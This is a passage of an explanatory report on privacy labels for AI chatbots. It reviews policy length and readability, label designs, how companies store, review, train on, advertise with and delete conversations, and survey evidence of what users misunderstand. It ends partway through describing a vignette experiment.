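# Privacy labels for AI chatbots: whether users understand them, and how to test them before making them compulsory

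## What a privacy label is and why one is proposed for chatbots

A privacy label is a short notice about what a company does with people's data. Every product's label has the same layout and vocabulary, so people who have learned to read one can read them all and compare products, as they can with nutrition labels on food. Researchers and companies have designed privacy labels for websites, phone apps and connected home devices, and labels are now being proposed for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbot users might want to know whether the company will use their conversations to train, or adjust, its AI models, how long it will keep them, and whether staff or contractors will read them.

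### Notice and consent

People now have to get those facts from the privacy policy, the full legal text describing how a company handles personal data. Lawyers call this approach notice and consent. The company publishes its practices, the customer reads them and decides whether to use the service, and going ahead counts as agreement. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, trace the US version to the Federal Trade Commission's power to make businesses give notice of their data practices and keep to what they have published. They also point out that this approach leaves the customer to investigate the company.

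Few customers read privacy policies. Only 2% of New Zealanders always read those of the websites they visit, according to a 2020 newspaper figure cited in Auckland University of Technology's *Can gen AI be a privacy expert?* (2026), though more must read one occasionally. King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading them all would take hundreds of hours. Companies also revise their terms, and *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of the contracts that come with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), plausibly suggests that customers don't read the revisions either.

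Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of leading chatbot developers' privacy policies, up to August 2025, and found an average length of 3,346 words. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives 250 words a minute as a typical reading speed for people who have finished secondary school. At that speed, the average policy takes a little over 13 minutes to read, and those of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, take more than 22. Cawley's *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (2026), a September article in the technology magazine TechRadar, gives a higher figure than the 13-minute average, possibly because policies have grown since 2025 or because it covers different documents.

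Both figures probably make the policies look better than they are, because the text is hard to read. Tao and colleagues applied a standard formula that converts the length of words and sentences into years of US schooling. The median chatbot policy of 2025 scored 15.7, roughly the end of a bachelor's degree, against 13.2 for ordinary software policies in 2019. In the summer of 2026, Incogni, a company that sells data-removal services, used a different formula in its *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) and rated the policies behind all 13 chatbots at college-graduate level. These formulas use only surface features of the text, so they don't test whether readers understand it. Tao and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the sentences in 2025 policies contained a hedging word such as "might" or "sometimes". The share was already 72% for general software in 2021,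 so the hedging has little to do with chatbots. Some hedges are also accurate, as when a company writes "may" because it keeps some chats longer than others.

None of this makes chatbots very unusual. An early study of the 75 most popular US websites, reported by Out-Law, found that the average privacy policy was 2,500 words long and took ten minutes to read. Someone who relies on one chatbot every day could also reasonably spend twenty minutes, once, finding out how it works.

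Spending twenty minutes on one document is not enough to learn how a company uses people's chats. King and colleagues found that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relied on at least six policies to govern this use. Google and Meta have general policies covering their whole business. Tao and colleagues left these out of their averages for that reason, but a user of Gemini or Meta AI may still need to read them. The documents also change. Tao and colleagues counted 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months.

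In *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what chatbot companies' privacy documents lack from what users fail to find in them. They gathered privacy worries that users of five chatbots had posted on Reddit and had an AI model compare each worry with the relevant company's privacy documents, 33 in all. The comparison found 3,137 mismatches. In 40.7% of them, the company had covered the point but the user did not know it or could not find it. A label could most plausibly reduce this share. In another 9.1%, the company had covered the point but the user did not believe it. In the remaining half, the documents were vague or incomplete, so a label would help only if it required the company to disclose something new. The percentages are rough, because people who post about privacy on Reddit are not typical users and the model scored about 75 out of 100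 when its sorting of mismatches was checked against expert judgment.

Privacy matters more with chatbots because of what people type into them. King and colleagues observe that a conversation can reveal far more about a person's circumstances than a web form or a search query, and that users also share documents, images and voice recordings. Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of five services in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and describes people confiding health symptoms, legal strategies and relationship crises to systems that have no duty of confidentiality like a doctor's or lawyer's. Christakis argues that the design encourages intimacy while the companies reserve broad rights in text that most users will never read.

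### From the food packet to the chatbot

Privacy labels are modelled on the Nutrition Facts panel, which has appeared on most packaged food in the United States since 1994. The panel works because producers cannot choose its order, units or wording. According to *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of how to label one privacy technique, Kelley and colleagues built one of the first equivalents for personal data. They published it in 2009 as a "nutrition label" for privacy, a grid with kinds of data down the side and uses across the top, and tested it in an online experiment in 2010. Also in 2009, US regulators issued a model privacy notice for banks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on privacy documents, includes a 2020 paper that asked experts what to put on a label for connected devices. Apple made privacy labels compulsory for new apps in its App Store in December 2020, and Google followed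 with its own for Android apps in 2022. The chatbot version came in July 2026, when Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. They include an "info card" that describes a chatbot's abilities, limits and handling of data in one place.

Chatbot apps for phones already carry the app stores' privacy labels. Apple asks developers which types of data an app collects, how they use the data, whether they link it to a person's identity and whether they use it for tracking, according to *PrivacyAkinator* (2026), a study of a privacy tool for developers. One reason to propose another label is that these questions suit a weather app or a game but leave out how long a company stores a conversation and who reads it. Singapore's regulator had a broader reason. As the law firm Rajah & Tann explains in *IMDA Issues Guidelines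 for Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), the information that companies already publish may be too technical, scattered across terms of service, privacy notices and blog posts, or too simple because it is meant for marketing.

Privacy labels are only partly comparable to food labels. A laboratory can measure the salt in a tin of soup without the manufacturer's help, but outsiders can rarely see what happens to a conversation on a company's servers. The salt is also the same for everyone who eats the soup, whereas how long a company stores a chatbot conversation, or whether it uses the conversation for training, can depend on the customer's settings, the type of account or what the customer wrote. A privacy label has to account for these differences.

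### Four designs

Label designs differ mainly in who does the judging. With a pass/fail mark, the standard-setter does all of it, and users can see the result at a glance. But the obvious standards for chatbots would do little to distinguish between them. Incogni found that most providers train on consumer conversations by default and let users opt out. A mark that ruled out training by default would go to almost no well-known chatbot, and a mark that accepted any working opt-out would go to most of them.

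A grade, like the A-to-G scale on European refrigerators, shows how much products differ, but it combines different kinds of things into one score. Incogni's ranking of 13 services is in effect a grading scheme, with 11 weighted criteria and up to 23 risk points. Vibe, from the French company Mistral AI, ranked best overall but only fifth for transparency. ChatGPT ranked second, although training is on by default for ordinary accounts. Most of the services scored near 14 points, so a modest change in the weights could reorder the middle of the table. Someone who cares only about training also learns little from the total.

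The descriptive table, which Kelley and colleagues chose for their prototype, lists facts in a fixed order and gives no verdict, so readers must weigh the facts themselves. This suits privacy, where people disagree about what matters. One user worries about employees reading chats, another about a stored record that a court could demand. But the table takes effort to use, and a reader who does not know what "model training" is will learn nothing from a row with that heading.

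Designers can also split the label into a brief summary and details that appear when the user taps. Apple's label works roughly like this, and the *SoK* survey covers a 2024 study of expandable grids as a way to make Apple's label easier to use. Splitting the label helps it fit on a phone screen, but tends to push exceptions into the details, which fewer people open. For a chatbot, an exception may be what a particular user needs to know.

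### What counts as understanding a label

Comprehension of a label has three levels: finding a fact, understanding it and applying it to one's own case. People can succeed at one level and fail at the next.

Readers of a privacy label have to find the line that answers their question. According to Incogni, the Gemini setting that stops Google from training on future chats is called "Gemini Apps Activity", and a user scanning the menu for the word "training" could miss it. A label would have the same problem if it put the information under a heading that readers did not connect with their question.

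A reader understands a label entry if they can explain it in their own words. Suppose the entry is "Model training: you can opt out". An opt-out means the use goes ahead unless the customer refuses, rather than only if the customer agrees. The reader should therefore be able to explain that the company is already training on the chats of everyone who has left the setting alone. They should also know that refusing affects only future training, since Incogni found no service that would remove a person's data from a model after training on it.

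Applying a label is harder, because readers have to combine it with their own circumstances. Tao and colleagues noted an exception to the training opt-out in Anthropic's 2025 privacy documents: the company would train on conversations that its safety team had flagged. If a user of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, switched training off and later wrote something that set off a safety flag, the company could still train on that chat under those terms, as Tao and colleagues describe them. A user who found and understood the opt-out but read no further would have false reassurance, the belief that the data is better protected than it is.

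### True, understandable, compulsory

A label can be accurate only if it matches the company's actual practice and someone can summarize that practice in a few lines without distorting it. Such a summary is harder to write than it looks. Incogni's researchers spent three weeks on the policies and still contradicted themselves on a simple fact, whether Anthropic trains on users' chats by default. They write in one passage of the ranking that a July 2026 change allows Anthropic to train on users' input unless they opt out, and in another that it trains only on the chats of users who opt in.

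Whether people can understand a label is a separate question that only experiments with readers can settle. An accurate label can still mislead readers, as the safety-flag example suggests. A clear but false label is worse, because its clarity makes people more likely to rely on it.

Even if labels were accurate and easy to follow, a law requiring them would still leave customers to read them, compare services and change the settings. King and colleagues object to this burden in notice and consent generally. A government could instead limit what companies may do with conversations, and Christakis explores alternatives of this kind. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said in May 2026 that the government might start with a voluntary framework and see how effective the labels were, Free Malaysia Today reported in *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding 'nutrition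 labels' to AI products* (2026).

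## What AI companies do with conversations

The writer of a privacy label has to know what happens to a chat after the user sends it. Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who led the 2025 study of chatbot policies, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not know what data the companies remove from chats before training on them. Most public knowledge therefore comes from what the companies publish, which two studies have compared across services.

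### Two comparisons

King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to anything about the chatbot. They then opened a new account with each service and collected the documents linked from the sign-up screens, chat window and settings. They read all 28 documents by hand and sorted the contents into categories, mostly from California's consumer privacy law, with new ones for AI training. A second team member checked each person's sorting.

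The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some companies than others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that allows Amazon to use interactions to improve its AI models. When a policy said a company "may" do something, they assumed that it does, unless the company explicitly ruled it out. This assumption is safer for users but could overstate what a company does. The companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the business agrees.

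Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. The study covers adults' text chats on consumer plans and uses privacy policies, help pages, settings screens and company announcements, all captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. This material is newer than King and colleagues' and includes more of what users see on screen, but no second reader checked the classifications. Where the documents were unclear, Christakis recorded the ambiguity instead of guessing. Neither study tested whether the companies do what they say they do.

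### Storage

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new antidepressant is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets, and uploads a photo of the prescription. The company's servers receive the question and the photo, generate an answer and, in an ordinary chat, save the exchange so the person can return to it.

How long the company keeps the exchange depends on the service. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. ChatGPT can also save uploaded files, such as the photo, separately from the chat, and deleting the chat does not delete the saved copy.

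People who do not want a lasting record can open a temporary chat, which does not appear in their history and, as long as it remains temporary, is not used to train models. The company still keeps a copy for up to 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google.

Other organizations may also handle the text. OpenAI says it stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, and sends some of it to providers for labeling and safety work. Christakis found that all five services promise in some form not to sell personal data, but users still can't tell from these promises which cloud hosts, support desks or analytics firms can see their words. Gemini can also pass data to other Google services, such as Maps, which then use it under Google's general privacy policy.

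### Safety checks and human readers

Software checks many chats for signs of abuse. During a chat, Anthropic runs classifiers, AI models that sort conversations by risk, as Christakis describes. It also summarizes a customer's chats across the account to detect patterns such as automated influence operations. If the person with the prescription then asked what dose would be dangerous, a classifier might flag the chat even though they were asking out of caution.

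Anthropic normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my data?*. The scores are numbers that help explain why the classifier reacted, so they reveal less than the chat itself. OpenAI and Google also keep some data longer for security reasons, but the pages cited here do not state a maximum, so Anthropic's periods may look long partly because it publishes them.

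People may also read the chats. OpenAI lists four reasons why its staff or contractors may do so: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping the user or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Google's reviewers see a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Users can stop this review of future chats by turning off the "Keep Activity" setting, but Google says human reviewers may still help with safety and security.

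Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic removes the link to the user before review. This makes it harder to identify the writer but does not remove names or other identifying details from the text. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

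When a company disconnects a copy of a chat from the user's account, deleting the account's history no longer deletes that copy. Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. The companies do not normally tell users whether a reviewer has chosen one of their chats, so users cannot tell whether deletion has removed every copy.

Christakis credits Gemini with being the only one of the five services to warn users in its interface about reviewers. But the warning Christakis quotes comes from Google's online privacy hub, which a user could easily miss. OpenAI now has a similar warning on a help page, which asks people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

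### Selection for training

AI companies may train their models on a user's chats if the user's settings allow it. ChatGPT's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off without losing their chat history. On Gemini, "Keep Activity" controls both saved history and training, so if users refuse training, new chats no longer appear in their history. Christakis argues that this pressures people to accept training so that they can continue earlier conversations.

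Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train Claude on consumer chats unless users submitted feedback or otherwise agreed. It then asked existing users to choose in a pop-up window whether to allow training, and told them that after October 8 they could not keep using the service without choosing, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). The choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps data. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data in its training systems for up to five years, after removing details that point to the user. This longer period applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes.

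Anthropic's wording ("if you allow us") suggests that users opt in to training, but Christakis found the setting on by default, so users have to opt out. Because new users also see the choice when they sign up, Christakis considers the option to refuse one of the more visible among the five services.

Opting out of training covers different chats at different companies. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, which suggests that older ones may remain eligible. Anthropic says it will exclude both previous and new chats from future training. The difference matters to someone who discusses a diagnosis and finds the setting a month later.

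Users who have refused training can also undo that refusal without meaning to. If they click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The person asking about antidepressants might click thumbs up because the answer was clear, and so allow OpenAI to train on everything they had written about their health in that chat. Christakis found the same exception at Grok, explained on a help page but not beside the setting itself.

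Google also has a version of this exception. When someone with "Keep Activity" off sends feedback, Google collects context that can include the last 24 hours of their chats, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technology. This appears to cover chats other than the one the feedback is about. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, while Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

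ChatGPT has further exceptions for particular features. Voice mode has its own data-sharing control, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has one for information about the user's programming environment. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access programs for more sensitive work, which few ordinary users will ever use. It may use some sessions in these programs to improve its models even if the main setting is off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

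The rules for Grok and DeepSeek are less clear. People who use Grok through the social network X can use X's privacy settings to refuse to have their conversations used for training, and the separate Grok service has its own controls. But terms that X introduced in January 2026 give it a license to use prompts and answers "for any purpose", which Christakis thinks may weaken the refusal. DeepSeek's policy gives users a right to refuse training, but Christakis could not find a clear description of the setting.

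Companies may remove personal information from the chats they select before training on them. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. The 2025 Microsoft documents that King and colleagues read are more specific and list what the company removes, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Someone could still be recognizable from their story even after these steps.

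### Memory and advertising

Chatbots can also use a conversation to personalize later ones. ChatGPT's memory feature can save facts about the user, so a month after the person asked about antidepressants, ChatGPT might take their prescription into account. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training, so turning one off does not turn off the other. Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, also had memory on by default in May 2025, according to King and colleagues.

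Advertising is the newest use. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and has since been extending them to other countries, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a consumer subscription, but not on other plans. OpenAI excludes chats about health, mental health and politics, so the antidepressant question should not trigger an ad. In an example from Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, someone on the Free plan who asks for help choosing a mattress could see an ad that ChatGPT selected because of the question.

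ChatGPT can base ads on the current chat even when ad personalization is off. When it is on, ChatGPT can also use past chats, memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Christakis found that personalization was on by default in the US test. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reported that OpenAI promised to ask users in Europe before personalizing ads.

OpenAI gives advertisers aggregated figures, such as total views and clicks, but not users' chats. The ads are still connected to the chats, though some readers could infer otherwise from this policy.

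Rival services have made promises about advertising that may not last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads "a last resort" in May 2024, less than two years before the test began. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads but said it would explain why if it ever had to reconsider. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini, and in May Google was still telling users that it did not use their chats to show them ads. On December 5, Dosi (2026) reported in the Italian news article *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that a Google DeepMind job advertisement revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations. These plans do not mean that Google will launch the ads.

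### Deletion and what remains

When the user deletes the chat about antidepressants, it disappears from their history at once. OpenAI and Anthropic say they then delete it from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for those it must keep for security or legal reasons. Flagged chats, separately saved files and copies that reviewers have read can also remain, as described above.

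Deletion does not undo training either. During training, software measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text and then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Training calculates how the model's error would change if a weight increased a little, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Deleting the text of a chat afterwards does not change the weights. The company cannot simply subtract the chat's contribution, because every later adjustment started from weights that the chat had already influenced. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the chat, which is far too expensive to do for one user.

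Anthropic tells users that it will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but that their data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way. Regulators can demand more. King and colleagues noted in a 2025 study that the Federal Trade Commission had made three companies delete both the personal information they used for AI training and the algorithms built with it, but had not required this of a large chatbot developer.

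One chat among a vast number usually has a tiny effect on a model's weights, but models can memorize parts of their training text. Christakis describes an experiment, reported in February 2026, in which A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale prompted commercial models to continue passages from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book with high accuracy, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

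A private chat is much harder to extract than a famous novel, which probably appears many times in the training data. The researchers also knew the novel's opening words, but a stranger looking for someone's chat would not usually know how the chat begins. Google's own tests of Gemini 2.5 found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorized, although this result depends on how Google detected memorization. The risk is therefore probably small for most users and greater for someone who repeatedly enters the same distinctive text.

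On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked each of the five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. All five first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as replacing real details with placeholders. Christakis did not treat these answers as evidence of what the companies do, because chatbots can make false statements about how they handle data.

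### Seven services compared

The table summarizes these practices and gives the date of each service's terms. The entries for ChatGPT and Gemini come from the OpenAI and Google pages cited above, those for Claude from Anthropic's pages and Christakis, and those for Grok and DeepSeek from Christakis. The entries for Meta AI and Copilot come from King and colleagues, who did not compare advertising. These two are the most likely to be out of date.

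| Service | Terms as of | Training on chats | How to refuse | Retention | Human review | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Aug.–Dec. 2026 | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | For abuse, support and legal matters; also for model improvement unless the user refuses | On the Free and Go plans |
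| Gemini | May 2026 | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | A subset of chats, to improve services; for safety even after refusal | Chats not used to show ads |
| Claude | Feb.–July 2026 | On unless the user turns it off | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training systems if the user allows training; up to 2 years for flagged chats | For safety; for improvement, depending on settings and feedback | None |
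| Meta AI | May 2025 | On by default | No clear route | Indefinite | Not specified in the policies, though contractors have described reading chats | Not compared |
| Copilot | May 2025 | On by default, but not for uploaded files or signed-in users under 18 | Opt-out available | Not indefinite | Not specified | Not compared |
| Grok | Feb. 2026 | On by default | Privacy settings on X, or separate controls in the Grok service | About 30 days for deleted and private chats, with exceptions | By authorized staff, for improvement, security and legal reasons | None disclosed in chats |
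| DeepSeek | Feb. 2026 | Allowed by the policy; default unclear | Right to refuse, but no clearly described setting | No clear period for reviewed chats | By authorized staff when necessary | None disclosed |

The services' entries in the training column are nearly the same, so a customer choosing between them would learn more from how to opt out of training and how long chats are kept. The retention periods are not directly comparable, though. ChatGPT's 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, whereas Gemini deletes chats after 18 months without the user doing anything. A user who never deletes anything would leave a longer record at ChatGPT, despite its shorter listed period.

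King and colleagues write that every company appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, but their summary table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Both can be true if Google, Microsoft and Anthropic delete ordinary chats but keep some material for safety investigations or quality checks. Either statement alone could mislead readers about those three companies.

### A court order and a bankruptcy

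A court can change what happens to chats people have already written. In 2025, in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and many business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers whose contracts ruled out any storage.

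OpenAI had told users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days unless it was legally obliged to keep them. Some users had evidently missed the exception. A post on X expressing disbelief that OpenAI was saving deleted chats for a judge drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege*. OpenAI was also keeping temporary chats, which people may have chosen because they wanted no lasting record.

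OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The following month, it said it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September because the newspaper was still demanding it, but that this would not include conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said the data was locked away for legal purposes and open only to a small legal and security team. OpenAI opposed the order in court and calls the newspaper's lawsuit baseless, so its page gives one side of the dispute. Still, it shows that a chat deleted in the summer of 2025 could remain on OpenAI's servers that autumn, and that whether it did might depend on the country it came from.

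People's data can also move to another organization when a company is sold. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and in July its customers' data passed to the buyer, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. If a chatbot company were sold in the same way, the buyer could acquire conversations in which people had confided in its chatbot.

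## What users believe happens to their conversations

A label is most useful where people are wrong about a company's practices or unaware of them. The most detailed evidence on what people know comes from *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not mention privacy in the invitation. All but one had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a degree. Some people in a pilot did not know what model training was, so the researchers put a short definition at the start of the survey. Users who have never read such a definition may know less than the results suggest.

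### Refusing training and deleting chats

Malki and colleagues showed participants the settings screen of an invented chatbot and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. The correct answer, chosen by 54%, was that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them. The remaining 10% thought training would continue anyway.

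The researchers also asked what would happen, and when, if ever, after a user deleted all their chats. Most respondents (76%) expected the company to erase the chats permanently at once, though deletion can take weeks and some copies can remain. About 53% expected the model to eventually lose the patterns it had learned from the chats, including 32% who expected this immediately. Only 47% said it would never happen. The answers about deleting a whole account were similar.

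Many participants do not seem to have held these beliefs firmly. Malki and colleagues also report that 98% thought information could remain in a model after someone deleted the original. At least half the sample must therefore have accepted this possibility and also expected deletion to clear the model. Both answers can be sincere, because people can think something possible without expecting it in their own case. But the share of users counted as wrong probably depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

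Some people are also unsure how to delete a chat. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health suggested using the settings, contacting customer support, closing the browser or asking the chatbot to delete the conversation. One thought she would have to type "Delete" but had little confidence that it would work. A label that only said "you can delete your chats" would not help her much.

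People are confused about training on their conversations even when a company lets them opt out. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compared chatbots with different privacy controls. Participants' odds of being willing to use a chatbot were about a third as high when it had a training opt-out as when it had a button for deleting conversations. The most common worry was not knowing how training works, and some participants were unsure whether their chats would train only their own copy of the chatbot or a model that everyone shares. A label that mentions a training opt-out without explaining it could therefore discourage people from using a service that offers one.

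### Staff, health law and popularity

Only 40% of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard that a company's staff might read users' chats, but 91% thought it possible. Most users, then, have never heard of the practice, and few are convinced that nobody reads their chats. This lack of knowledge should be easier to correct than a false belief, since a label could include one plain line about it.

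In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, seven of the 21 people interviewed thought that rules such as HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, protected these conversations. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work for them, so it does not cover most chatbot companies. A label that lists a company's practices would not correct this belief, because the user is wrong about the law. The label would have to state that medical confidentiality does not apply.

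Many people also judge a chatbot's privacy by its popularity. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US adults by video between August and October 2025 for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Google partly funded the work and employs one of the researchers. Fourteen participants said popularity had influenced their choice of AI tool, and ten of these took it as a sign of better security and privacy. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that any problem would affect everybody else too.

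Although a large company has more to lose from a scandal and reporters watch it more closely, its popularity is a poor guide to how it uses chats. King and colleagues found that even the market leaders appear to train on chats by default.

Users also misjudge how much a model can infer from what they write. In June and July 2025, Wang, Taft and colleagues (*Beyond PII*, 2025) gave 240 people in the United States short texts and asked which of eight characteristics, such as age, occupation or income, an AI model could infer from each one. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to hide a characteristic, they succeeded 28% of the time. The texts were artificial online comments, so the results may not apply exactly to chats. A label could warn users that models can make such inferences, but it could not show what a particular message reveals.

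| Belief or gap | How common | Who was asked |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of training removes what the model has learned | 36% | 211 UK users, Malki and colleagues |
| Opting out of training has no effect | 10% | Same survey |
| Deleting all chats eventually removes what the model has learned | 53% | Same survey |
| Deleting all chats erases them permanently at once | 76% | Same survey |
| Had not heard that staff may read chats | 60% | Same survey |
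| Health-privacy law covers chatbot conversations | 7 of 21 | People using chatbots for mental health, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* |
| A popular tool protects users better | 10 of 21 | US users of AI tools, Cao and colleagues |

The interview counts show that a belief exists, but the groups are too small to show how common it is among chatbot users generally.

### Distrust of companies

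People who overestimate what a setting does may still distrust the company behind it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. On average, participants rated their agreement that their chats would stay private at 40, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Answers varied widely, so many people did expect privacy. Most (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails but below text messages. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

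A second US survey, *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), suggests similar doubts. It collected answers from 267 chatbot users over four months, through social media and acquaintances. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly, 2.30 for feeling well informed about data practices before starting to use a chatbot, and 2.38 for reviewing the privacy policy or terms. About 61% were under 35 and most had degrees, so they don't represent all users. The 2.30 average measures how informed people felt, and someone who wrongly believes that deleting a conversation removes it from a model might feel very well informed.

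Larger polls show how many people a label might reach, but reveal less about what they know. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that about half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. Pew questioned 5,119 adults in February, according to Good Morning America. Good Morning America also reported a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for users. The Next Web (2026) reported that 71% of people in Pew's data expected AI to make personal data less secure, though some of Pew's questions about attitudes came from earlier surveys. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative to the big chatbots, so it benefits from alarming figures.

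Cao and colleagues' interviews help explain the distrust. Eight of the 21 participants doubted what companies publish about security and privacy. One had learned that ChatGPT users' conversations had appeared in Google's search results, and wondered whether the same could happen with Gemini, Copilot or the AI in her bank account. Three doubted that the privacy controls worked, partly because they could not check. One of them could tell ChatGPT to disregard earlier sessions but had no way of knowing whether it did. Six complained of long, difficult documents, and one called the legal language "a smokescreen to confuse people".

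These users, like some of those Liu and colleagues studied on Reddit, would have little reason to believe a label the company filled in itself. Four of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted independent audits. One suggested combining government and private certification, as with organic food, because each would make up for the other's weaknesses.

### What users ask for

When Cao and colleagues asked what information people wanted, nine of the 21 participants said they wanted to know who could access their data, and eight of those were worried about outside companies. Five wanted to know what the company stored, trained on or inferred about them. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half the participants also wanted to know who could see their conversations, and some wanted industry standards that would make this information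 easier to find. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 47 people used the open questions to ask for more transparency, education or accountability. They wanted shorter, simpler information that was easier to see in the app, and one asked for clearer guidance on retention and opt-outs.

Twenty of Cao and colleagues' participants also sketched what they would like to see. Before choosing a chatbot, they generally preferred a short summary that let them compare services. Once they were using one, they wanted more detail and finer control. Some wanted settings for a single conversation, which makes sense because one person may ask the same chatbot for a recipe and for legal advice.

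All 20 sketches included something fixed, such as a label, and eight added interactive parts, such as cards that open to show more or an AI assistant that answers questions about privacy. Nine participants wanted the information and settings to be easier to find. Eight wanted a brief explanation whenever they changed a setting, with a chance to reconsider. One wanted a warning like those on cigarette packets every time the app opened, but people who use a chatbot several times a day would probably soon stop reading it.

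An experiment by Tran and colleagues complicates the request to know who receives the data. Each participant read 30 short descriptions of cases in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the participant had been told.

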